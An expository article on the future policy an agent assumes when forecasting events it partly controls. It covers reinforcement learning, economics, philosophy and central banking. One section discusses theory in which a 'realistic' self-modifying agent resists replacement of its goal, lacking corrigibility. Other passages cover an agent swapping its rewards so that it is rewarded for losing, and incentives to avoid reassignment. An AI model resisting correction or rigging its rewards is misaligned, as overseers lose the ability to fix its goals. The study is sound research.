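# Which future policy an agent should assume when predicting events it partly influences

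## Why the probability of an event depends on what the agent will do later

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Many of the events an agent predicts depend partly on what it will do later. For example, a builder might estimate whether a house will be ready by June, or a robot might estimate whether it will finish a task before its operators switch it off. Neither can assign a probability without assuming something about its own later actions. Different assumptions give different probabilities, so if an agent acts on its predictions, the assumption it uses also affects what it does.

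Economists have worked on versions of this problem since 1955. Philosophers, planning researchers and AI safety researchers have also worked on it, often with little contact between fields. Four answers recur. The agent can assume that it will keep acting as it actually does, follow some other policy (often the best one), follow a fixed default, or follow a policy consistent with the prediction itself.

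### A reviewer who puts things off

A journal invites a reviewer to review a book. Declining gives him a free month, which has a utility of 4. Accepting has a utility of 10 if he writes the review and 0 if he does not. Nothing prevents him from writing it, and he would certainly finish if he acted as well as he can. But he procrastinates, and given how he behaves now, the probability that he will write it is only 0.1.

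Accepting is worth 10 times the chance that he writes the review, so it beats declining whenever that chance is above 0.4. But he could use several different values for that chance, and philosophers have argued for decades over what someone in his position ought to do. Such a person appears as the lazy Rick in Zimmerman's *Actualism and possibilism* (2010) and as Professor Procrastinate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

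### Histories, policies and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act from numerical rewards, has useful terms for this problem. In each round, the agent acts and the world returns an observation. The record so far is called a history, and a complete history covers all *n* rounds, where *n* is fixed. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it may face. The reviewer's policy therefore covers what he would do after accepting, even if he always declines.

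A reward is a number that scores how things went. Value is the total reward expected from a given point on if the agent's actions follow a stated policy, called the continuation policy. Without a continuation policy, "the value of accepting" has no definite meaning.

The world's contribution is a model, μ, which gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the probability of a complete history as a product with two factors per round:

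$$P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, \pi)\; P(o_i \mid h_{i-1} a_i, \mu)$$

Here $a_i$ is the action in round *i*, $o_i$ is the observation that follows it, and $h_{i-1}$ is the history before round *i*. The agent's policy determines one factor in each round, and the world determines the other. An agent with a perfect model of the world but no view about its own policy therefore knows only half of the factors.

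### The probability of an event

To get from histories to events, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give each event X an indicator, $I_X$. The indicator is 1 on every complete history in which X happened and 0 on every complete history in which it did not. Values in between cover histories that leave the matter open: if X is "the coin came up heads" and the agent never sees the coin, $I_X$ is 1/2 throughout. The probability of X, after a history *h* and under a policy π, is then

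$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid h, \pi)\, I_X(h_n)$$

The probability of X is the sum of the probabilities of every possible ending in which X has happened, given what has happened so far and how the agent will act.

For the reviewer, let *h* be "he has accepted" and X be "he writes the review". Only two endings remain, with indicators 1 and 0, so the sum is the probability that π assigns to writing, and the answer depends only on the policy. Now suppose the post loses one review in twenty, and let X be "the editor receives the review". Then μ contributes a factor of 0.95, and the probability under his current policy falls from 0.1 to 0.095. Even if he knew everything about the postal service, he could not forecast X without assuming a policy.

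The indicator $I_X$ assigns a number to each complete history, as a reward function does in Armstrong and O'Rourke's setting. Replacing $I_X$ with a reward function R in the same sum gives the value of π. Predicting an event and estimating a value are therefore the same calculation, and whoever picks a continuation policy for one has to pick it for the other.

Some work in reinforcement learning makes the policy an explicit part of the prediction question. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes "general value functions", which predict the accumulated future amount of some signal. Each is defined by the signal, the policy, and the rate at which later amounts lose weight. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) gives the example of a taxi's probability of hitting a wall under a given policy, which differs between a careful driver and one who acts at random.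 An outside observer needs the policy too. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) fixes the agent's policy before estimating, for example, whether a self-driving car will run a red light within a minute.

### Riggable and unriggable events

Sometimes π drops out. The chance of rain on the day of the reviewer's deadline is the same whether he writes, sleeps or emigrates. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after every history, its probability is the same under every policy:

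$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for all } h, \pi, \pi'$$

An event is riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy. The paper's example is a robot that can hand out more over-18 wristbands at a concert to sell more drinks later. The agent can assign a probability to an unriggable event without specifying its policy. A riggable event has no defined probability until a policy is specified, so the agent can only give a range from the lowest to the highest probability that any policy produces. For the reviewer who has accepted, that range is 0 to 1, which gives no information.

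Whether an event is riggable also depends on what the agent knows about the world. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier source of reward (10 against 1). If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so "the child aims at banking" is riggable. If the child, in the same family, instead considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the probability of banking is 1/2 whichever parent it asks, so the event is unriggable.

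Unriggability also doesn't remove every incentive to interfere, as another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin will decide its side. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins; on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it ends up with the reward for a white win is 1/2 either way, so that event is unriggable. But the agent has a strong reason to make the swap, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. The agent can still choose which side goes with which reward, so Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property, "uninfluenceable", for cases where the environment alone determines the outcome. Unriggability is enough for forecasting the event, but it may not be enough for predicting what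 the agent will want to do.

### Four assumptions, four forecasts

The reviewer has about as much control over whether he writes the review as an agent can have over any event, so he has to assume some future policy to predict whether he will. The table applies each of the four candidate policies to the moment after he accepts.

| Assumption | What he supposes about his later conduct | Chance of writing | Worth of accepting | Compared with 4 for declining |
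|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | He goes on acting as he really acts, mistakes and interruptions included | 0.1 | 1 | Decline |
| Off-policy | He follows a policy other than his real one; here, the best available | 1 | 10 | Accept |
| Default | He follows a fixed reference policy; here, that of an average reviewer | 0.6 | 6 | Accept |
| Equilibrium | He follows a policy that remains his choice once the forecast is known and acted on | 0.5 | 5 | Accept |

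Only the on-policy forecast favors declining. If his habits are what they seem, declining is the better choice, because a reviewer who accepts expecting 10 will get 1 on average.

Suppose the editor announces a forecast *p* that the review will arrive, and sends more reminders the higher the forecast is, because reminders seem pointless when a review is unlikely to come. The reminders raise the reviewer's chance of writing to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the editor announces 0.1, the resulting reminders raise the chance to 0.18, so the forecast is too low. If the editor announces 1, the chance is 0.9, so the forecast is too high. The equilibrium is the only forecast that equals the chance it produces, so *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. An editor who started at 0.1 and kept revising the forecast to match the result would move to 0.18, then 0.244, and gradually approach 0.5. At 0.5, accepting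 is worth 5, so the editor accepts and the forecast remains correct.

So the on-policy figure of 0.1 is accurate only if nobody announces a forecast. Once announcements and reminders are part of the situation, how he "really acts" includes how he responds to them, and the accurate forecast is the fixed point. If the editor announces 0.1, accepting is worth 1.8 after the reminders, so the reviewer declines and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

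The reviewer cannot change the default figure of 0.6, because it describes other people. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that, for any riggable event X, the event "X would happen if the agent always followed this default policy" is unriggable. The agent may still revise the probability of this event as it learns more about the world, but it cannot raise or lower that probability by planning to act one way or another. A design can also use more than one assumption about the agent's future policy. For example, one of the payments that Armstrong and O'Rourke define is a value under the best policy minus a value under the agent's own policy.

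"Off-policy" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense it covers any policy that the agent is not following, so the average reviewer's 0.6 is off-policy too. In the narrow sense it means the best policy, a usage that probably comes largely from Q-learning. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) uses the broad definition, a target policy that differs from the behaviour policy, and gives Q-learning as the best-known case. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action would bring if the agent acted optimally afterwards, though the agent itself may sometimes try an exploratory action. The real and assumed policies can therefore be nearly identical in Q-learning. They are as far apart as 0.1 and 1 in the reviewer's case, where an error that is negligible in Q-learning can be decisive.

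### Accurate forecasts and wanted incentives

To forecast accurately, an agent should assume the policy it will actually follow, including any effect the forecast has on that policy. But the agent's designer also has to consider what each assumption gives the agent an incentive to do, because the most accurate assumption may not produce the behaviour the designer wants.

Leaving the announcements aside, suppose the reviewer can also clear a week in his diary, which lowers the value of accepting by 2 but raises his real chance of writing the review to 0.8. Under the on-policy assumption, he should do this, because accepting is then worth 8 − 2 = 6, more than the 4 he would otherwise get. If he assumes he will act as well as he can, he sees no point in clearing the week, since he expects to finish anyway. He also sees no point if he uses the average reviewer's probability of 0.6, because that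 figure doesn't depend on his own diary. In this case, accuracy and good conduct go together, because he clears the week only if he foresees his own laziness.

Suppose he has cleared the week, and the editor wants to move him to a more urgent book, though his pay still depends on the first one. If he bases his forecast on what he will actually do, he expects the move to make him much less likely to write the first review, which gives him a reason to avoid the editor's calls. If he keeps using the average reviewer's 0.6, he expects the same pay either way and has no reason to resist the move. An editor who wants reviewers to accept reassignment might well prefer one who forecasts less accurately.

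Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a formal counterpart in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, their agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from the next step on, like a program that can rewrite its own code. An "ignorant" agent evaluates the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it rewrites that policy. This assumption is off-policy only in the broad sense, because the current policy need not be the best one or a default. A "realistic" agent evaluates the future using the policy it will actually follow. Both agents judge outcomes by their current goals.

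The ignorant agent assigns every rewrite of itself the same value as no rewrite, so it has no reason either to modify itself or to refrain, and it may wreck its own circuitry without foreseeing any loss. If the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, it only switches to policies that serve its original goal equally well. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug that would let it permanently set its own satisfaction to the maximum. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because its later self would be content with any move and would therefore win fewer games.

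These theorems concern an idealised agent that can make any modification at any time and knows exactly what each will do, so they do not describe how any existing system behaves. They do show that the two considerations can conflict. The realistic agent performs better, but Everitt and colleagues note that if its designers gave it the wrong goal and try to replace that goal, the agent will resist. It lacks corrigibility, the disposition to let operators correct it or shut it down. The ignorant agent has no motive to resist because it predicts its own future behaviour incorrectly. The same error leaves it with no reason to avoid damaging itself, so a designer who wants an agent that is indifferent to correction has to find a way to achieve this without also making it careless about self-damage.

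## From 1955: economists and philosophers on predicting one's own later choices

The reviewer in the earlier example plans badly because he procrastinates. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) gave an influential explanation of why someone might make a plan and then predictably abandon it. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of something to consume over a period and picks the plan that looks best today. He concluded that, in general, this person would not keep to the plan if free to reconsider it, even if tastes, means and everything else turned out exactly as expected.

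In Strotz's model, the person at time τ ranks consumption plans by

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it gives at that time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far *t* is from the present, τ. The weights shift as τ advances, so the plan that maximised the total yesterday may no longer do so today.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later, when they can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Suppose someone gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. A month ahead, they value the $110 at 55 and the $100 at 50, so they prefer to wait for the $110. When the day comes, they still value the $110 at 55 but now value the $100 at 100, so they prefer the $100, even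 though they have learned nothing new.

Strotz proved that such reversals are impossible only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$. The ratio between the weights of two neighbouring days is then always *k*, however far off the days are. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose weights also change with age. These agents keep to their plans in every environment only if the weights they use at each later time are proportional to the original ones.

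### Naive, sophisticated and binding choice

Someone whose weights do not have this form can make mistakes by not noticing that they don't. Strotz called such people "spendthrifts", and later economists call them naive. A naive planner assumes they will later carry out the plan that looks best now. This assumption is off-policy, because their later self will follow a different plan.

A person who does notice can try to remove the later choice, which Strotz called precommitment. His examples include Christmas clubs (savings schemes that people join despite low returns), joining the army, and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were certain about the future. Because they are uncertain, they also value being able to change their minds and will even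 pay for it.

If a person can't bind themselves to their present plan, or if doing so is impractical, they can predict how they will later deviate from it and plan around those deviations. Strotz described this as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Economists call such a person sophisticated. The sophisticated planner makes the on-policy assumption, while precommitment changes the policy so that the present plan becomes an accurate forecast.

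Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated planners save the same amounts if utility is logarithmic, so an observer who saw only their savings could not tell which assumption a planner was making.

### A game between successive selves

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest living brother controls the estate. This suggests treating each moment's self as a separate player in a game. Each player controls one action and cares about the whole sequence of rewards, but weighs those rewards differently from the other players.

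Lattimore and Hutter work through a short case. The first self gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps one, two and three. It can take a reward of 4 at once, which ends the matter and is worth 2 × 4 = 8 to it. Or it can continue, in which case the second self chooses between two reward sequences:

- 1, 3, 0, which the first self values at 2 + 3 + 0 = 5
- 1, 1, 3, which the first self values at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9

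A naive first self continues, expecting 9. But the second self weights the rewards at steps two and three by 3 and 1, so it values the first sequence at 9 + 0 = 9 and the second at 3 + 3 = 6. It picks the first sequence, and the first self ends up with 5. A sophisticated first self works backwards from the last choice, foresees this, and takes the 8.

Working backwards in this way yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where no self, after any history, could do better by its own standards by changing its action while the other selves follow the policy. This is an early form of the equilibrium assumption, because each self acts on a forecast of what later selves will do, and that forecast is correct.

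An agent that might live forever has no last choice to work back from. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium policy still exists for such an agent if actions and observations are finite in number, rewards are bounded, and the expected value of rewards far in the future shrinks to zero. They cut off the agent's life at longer and longer horizons, solved each finite game by working backwards, and showed that some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium policy for the endless game. The theorem covers agents that know exactly how their weights will change, which most people don't know about themselves.

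The equilibrium need not be unique. For example, suppose an agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A naive agent always prefers collecting at the next step to collecting now, so it waits forever and gets nothing. There are exactly two equilibrium policies. Under one, the agent would collect at any odd-numbered step. It takes 1/2 at step one because its step-two self would wait and it doesn't care about the reward at step three. Under the other, it would collect at any even-numbered step, so it waits once and takes 2/3. Either policy correctly predicts what the agent will do if its successive selves all expect that policy. Here the first self can pick the better equilibrium because it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter found little work on how players should settle on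 one equilibrium in general. They took this as another reason to give agents weights that never cause the conflict.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

Sophistication helped in the case of the 8 and the 9, but it doesn't always. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe someone with a coupon for one film, which she can use on any of four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. On any Saturday, she gives full weight to a film seen that day and half weight to any later film. She cannot commit in advance to a particular week.

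Someone without this bias would wait for the film worth 13. The table shows what two biased filmgoers compare each Saturday if they still have the coupon.

| Saturday | Film today | Naive: expected from waiting | Naive choice | Sophisticated: expected from waiting | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 | Wait | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | Go |
| 2 | 5 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 | Wait | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | Go |
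| 3 | 8 | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 | Go | 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 | Go |
| 4 | 13 | None | Go | None | Go |

The naive filmgoer expects to wait for the last film, but goes on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. The columns for the sophisticated filmgoer have to be read from the bottom up. She knows that she would go on the third Saturday, so on the second Saturday waiting would get her only the film worth 8, which counts for 4, and she would go then instead. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore get her only the film worth 5, which counts for 2.5, so she goes that day and sees the worst of the four films.

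The sophisticated filmgoer forecasts her choices correctly at every step, yet she ends up with 3, while the naive filmgoer gets 8. The naive filmgoer waits through the first two Saturdays because she mistakenly believes she will hold out for the 13, and for the same reason she would see no need to bind herself. A sophisticated filmgoer who could bind herself to see a later film would do so on the first Saturday, because even at half weight the last two films are worth 4 and 6.5 to her, compared with 3 for that day's film.

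The ranking reverses if the activity is unpleasant. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's companion example, the person sees a film every Saturday but must skip one to write a report, so the same four numbers now measure what she gives up by missing each film. The naive person compares 3 today with 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 next week and puts the report off. She puts it off again on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), and has to miss the best film on the last. The sophisticated person foresees that she would put the report off on the third Saturday. On the second, she compares 5 now with 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 for the last week, and writes it. On the first Saturday she can wait, because she knows she will write it on the second.

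O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, because the sophisticated person expects less from waiting. Acting sooner helps someone inclined to postpone a chore, and when costs are immediate, sophisticated people always do at least as well as naive ones by the standards of their long-run preferences. Acting sooner usually hurts someone inclined to grab a treat, but sophisticated people can still do better when rewards are immediate. For example, a naive person who keeps waiting may end up choosing a very tempting option with a large delayed cost, after the sophisticated person has already settled for something else.

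People seem to be a mixture of sophisticated and naive about their own future behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only someone who expects to misbehave would pay for a device that limits their choices, so Christmas clubs are evidence of sophistication. But people also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower to stop smoking.

The reviewer who cleared a week in his diary did better by foreseeing his own laziness, because he could use the forecast to change his later conduct. The sophisticated filmgoer has no way to change hers, so her earlier selves can only respond to the forecast, which they do by giving up sooner.

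### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking what such a person ought to do. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, devised the case of Professor Procrastinate in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. It would be best if Procrastinate accepted an invitation to review and wrote the review, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and wrote nothing. He is able to write the review, but he would not write it if he accepted.

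Actualists hold that the value of an act depends on what would actually follow, including what the agent himself would do next, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he could perform over his life, so Procrastinate ought to accept. Actualists evaluate accepting on-policy, while possibilists evaluate it under the best policy. Both make the same prediction about Procrastinate but disagree about whether it should affect his obligations.

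The main argument for actualism is that possibilism can require the first step towards a disaster, however terrible. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept because he could write the review, even if his failure to deliver would ruin someone's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument from advice: a friend who knew him would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that good advice and true advice can differ. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, but he still ought to do so. Possibilists also distinguish what Procrastinate ought to do, which is accept and write, from what he ought to do given that he will not write, which is decline.

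Christopher Woodard argues for actualism with an example that involves only the agent's own interests. Smith would enjoy a trip but is afraid of flying, and if she bought a plane ticket she would not board. It is hard to believe that this fact has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman accepts the parallel and applies possibilism to both cases. Because boarding is within Smith's control, he holds that she should buy the ticket and board. The drawback is that she wastes her money if she follows only the first half of this recommendation.

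Possibilists object that actualism excuses vice. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more reliable colleague would have, only because he is unreliable. The objection gets stronger as the conduct gets worse. Suppose a murderer would kill ten people tomorrow if he killed nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he killed one person today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill someone today.

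Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson argued in 2019 that possibilism can also be too lenient. In their example, Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, which would be as good as anything else he could do. But he will give only if he spends tonight reading some moral philosophy, which bores him. Possibilism permits the video games because he *could* still give tomorrow, while actualism requires him to read because otherwise he won't give.

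Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep part of both views. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) separates two questions they raised: how to evaluate options, and which set of options to choose from. Procrastinate ought to decline if he is choosing between accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if he is choosing among whole courses of action. He cannot do both. Their reply, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought, because he ought to decline only because he would not write. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold. But this view gives up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also gives Procrastinate two answers when he asks whether to accept the invitation.

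Under securitism, which Douglas Portmore developed in a 2011 book, a course of action counts as an option only if the agent could now form an intention, along with reasonable beliefs and desires, that would lead him to carry it out. Suppose Procrastinate would fail to write because he would make a false promise when he accepted. He could make an honest promise instead, and then he would write, so he ought to accept. But if he would fail to write whatever he resolved today, he should decline, treating his later failure as he would treat someone else's.

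Drawing the line here gives odd results when an agent's powers change, though it seems sensible. In a case adapted from Jacob Ross, Sally is a decent person whose character will be corrupted within five years, through no fault of her own. The best she can secure today is that she will then kill one person instead of two. When the time comes, though, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Under securitism, it is true today that she ought to kill one person in five years, but in five years it will be true that she ought to kill nobody. Ross's own version avoids this by requiring an agent, at every moment, to do the best that is then under her control.

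Some philosophers distinguish two kinds of "ought". Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, argue that actualism and securitism share a problem and offer a "hybridist" alternative. Its moral "ought" is the possibilist one, while its practical "ought" takes the agent's failings into account and, as Timmerman explains elsewhere, may require her to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. Most of this literature assumes there is a definite fact about what the agent would do. *Probabilism* drops that assumption and develops a view for agents whose free choices are still open, which is closer to the position of the reviewer, who has a 0.1 chance of writing.

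### Whether someone who is still deciding can forecast the decision

Both sides of that debate accept that Procrastinate can predict what he will do. Wolfgang Spohn, in 1977, and later Isaac Levi denied that people can predict whether they will do something while they are deciding whether to do it, a view Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

The argument relies on the common practice of measuring a person's probability for an event by the price they would pay for a bet on it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers someone who is choosing between *a* and *b* and prefers *a*. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays an amount *S* if the person chooses *a*, and nothing otherwise. The person can take the bet and choose *a*, so any price below *S* gives a sure profit. The fair price is therefore *S*, and if betting prices measure probabilities, the person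 must be certain of choosing *a*. But someone who is certain of not choosing *b* no longer regards *b* as a real possibility, so they have nothing to deliberate about. With more options, the same reasoning makes the person certain of choosing one of the best. Rules of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because the person would already regard every option those rules reject as impossible.

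Levi thought a deliberating person could assign probabilities to their own choices without contradiction, but he wrote that these would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because they could play no part in calculating which option is best. An option's expected value depends on the probability of each outcome *given* that the person chooses it, not on how likely they are to choose it.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), draws a weaker conclusion from the betting argument. If the offer of a bet changes what a person will do, then betting is a poor way to measure that person's probability, but the probability may still exist. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rebuts many of the main arguments for the thesis and concludes that it is false. He also points out that people deliberate constantly, so if the thesis were true, their probabilities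 would always have gaps, which much of standard probability theory does not allow. For instance, the probability of X given A is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If A is an act under consideration and has no probability, this ratio is undefined, yet Levi's deliberator needs conditional probabilities of this kind.

Defenders of the thesis can answer this point with a 1929 paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, quoted in Liu and Price (2019), *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Ramsey said that a person can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in the other. On that view conditional probability is basic, and the ratio of unconditional probabilities is only one way to calculate it. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is verbal. For example, a phone assistant could keep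 a running estimate of what its owner will do next, and whether that estimate counts as the owner's probability depends on what "agent" and "probability" mean. They also note that James Joyce, a critic of Levi, holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, which is much of what Levi's side wanted.

The dispute matters less for most of the forecasts at issue here than it first seems to. Ramsey limited the point to the act now being decided. A person can predict a later act ("Shall I be able to keep it up?") by regarding the future self as someone else. So under the thesis, a reviewer who is deciding whether to accept can't assign a probability to accepting, but he can still think that he has a 0.1 chance of writing the review if he accepts. Cases are harder when a firm resolution today would settle whether he writes, because the writing is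 then arguably part of what he is deciding. Securitism also has to separate later acts that a present resolution would settle from those it would not.

### Central banks and their own interest rates

When central banks forecast inflation, they have to choose publicly which future interest rates to assume. Inflation over the next two or three years depends partly on those rates, which the banks themselves will set.

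The simplest choice is to assume by default that the interest rate will stay where it is. The Bank of England gave most prominence to forecasts of this kind until 2004, and the European Central Bank used them until 2006. They show clearly whether the current rate is adequate. But if the inflation target is 2% and the forecast at a constant rate is 3%, the bank will raise the rate, so the forecast describes a future that the bank intends to prevent.

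Both banks switched to assuming that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. This is usually more realistic than assuming a constant rate, but it is other people's forecast of what the bank will do, and the bank may disagree. Readers then have to infer the bank's own view. For example, if forecast inflation ends up below target on the market path, they may conclude that the bank expects to set lower rates than the markets expect.

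Some central banks publish their own interest-rate path, as New Zealand's has since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. This comes closest to Strotz's consistent planning, because the bank looks for a path it would still choose after seeing the resulting inflation forecast. The path can still be badly wrong. In the first half of the 2010s, Sweden's Riksbank repeatedly forecast that its rate would rise, but instead cut it below zero. A committee may also struggle to agree on a whole path, and the public may mistake the path for a promise.

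Jordi Galí, in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?* (2011), identified a deeper problem with forecasts that take an interest-rate path as given. In many standard models, people's spending and pricing decisions depend on what they expect the bank to do. If they believe the bank will keep to its path whatever happens, a rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which raises spending and helps to cause the expected inflation. One rate path is then compatible with many inflation paths. Galí compared three ways of removing this ambiguity and found that they generally gave different inflation forecasts for the same rate path, sometimes very different ones. A list of future rates leaves out what the bank would do if inflation turned out differently, which is part of its policy and affects the forecast even if the occasion never arises.

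Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in April 2024. He recommended that the Bank give less prominence to its central forecast based on the market path, and publish alternative scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy developed differently. He also discussed having the Bank publish its own expected rate path, but considered that a larger step and left it for later. The Bank has since made more use of scenarios, and in November 2025 it began publishing a short statement from each member of its rate-setting committee with the minutes. Its main projection that month still assumed the market path.

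## 1957 to 1998: the assumed future policy in planning and reinforcement learning

Strotz's planner could not rely on their later self because their preferences changed over time. In the same years, the mathematician Richard Bellman studied agents whose goal stays the same. If such an agent has the best plan today, the rest of that plan will still be best tomorrow. It can therefore assume that it will act as well as possible later, provided that it can carry out the actions it chooses. Much of planning theory and reinforcement learning relies on this assumption, and forecasts based on it go wrong when the agent cannot carry out those actions.

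### Bellman's principle of optimality

Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) sets out the principle of optimality, which is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that resulted. An agent can therefore score each option for today by assuming the best possible decisions afterwards, and it only has to compare today's options. If it instead listed every possible sequence of decisions, with ten options at each of twenty stages, it would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman developed the method into a book in 1957.

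One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate machine. Each time the owner uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed share of the gold left in that mine or breaks for good and extracts nothing. Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units of gold and Bonanza 60, a successful use extracts half of what is there, and the machine survives with probability 0.6 in Anaconda and 0.9 in Bonanza. If there is time for only one use, Anaconda is better, with an expected 0.6 × 50 = 30 against 0.9 × 30 = 27. If there is time for two, the owner has to add the best second use to each first use:

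- Anaconda first, then Bonanza: 0.6 × (50 + 27) = 46.2
- Bonanza first, then Anaconda: 0.9 × (30 + 30) = 54

Bonanza is now the better place to start, because the machine will probably survive to work in the richer mine. But this holds only if the owner will use the machine again. If the crew will go home after one use regardless of the plan, the owner should start with Anaconda.

Reinforcement learning uses the same idea in a more general form. A state is a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the future. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives two equations for the value of a state *s*. The first assumes the best later actions, and the second assumes a fixed policy π:

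$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_*(s')\,]$$

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

Here *p* is the probability that action *a* produces reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, and γ is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of rewards for each step of delay. Both equations add the next reward to the discounted value of the next state. The equation for $v_*$, the Bellman optimality equation, takes the maximum over actions. The equation for $v_\pi$ averages over actions, weighting each by the probability that π chooses it. If π is the policy the agent actually follows, $v_\pi$ is its on-policy value.

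### Howard's policy iteration

An agent can also find the best policy by first assuming that it will keep following its current one. Howard (2002) recalled in remarks from 1978 that this method, policy iteration, grew out of a study of how the retailer Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogues. The study used a model of the business with about 50 states and applied Bellman's equation repeatedly to find the best mailing policy. That policy took account of how a mailing would affect later seasons, so it did not maximise immediate profit. The expected gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year, but the calculation was slow on vacuum-tube computers. Howard suspected that there was a more direct method and spent about six months finding it.

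Policy iteration repeats two steps. The agent first calculates the value of every state under its current policy. Then, in each state, it looks for an action that would be better than its usual one if it followed the current policy afterwards. It adopts all of these changes at once and starts again with the new policy.

Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, considers a factory machine that is either running or broken. While it runs, the managers can pay for normal or expensive maintenance. When it breaks, they can call their own repair crew or a faster but more expensive outside crew. They start with a policy of normal maintenance and their own crew, which earns an average of 1 per unit of time. Under this policy, a running machine is worth 1 more than a broken one. Each breakdown therefore loses 1 in value, in addition to any money paid or received, and each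 repair gains 1.

| State and choice | Earnings per unit of time | Breakdowns or repairs per unit of time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, normal maintenance | 6 | 5 breakdowns | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Running, expensive maintenance | 4 | 2 breakdowns | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Broken, own crew | −3 | 4 repairs | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| Broken, outside crew | −5 | 7 repairs | −5 + 7 = 2 |

The managers switch to the more expensive choice in both states, and their average profit doubles to 2. When they recalculate, a running machine is still worth 1 more than a broken one, so every score stays the same and they stop.

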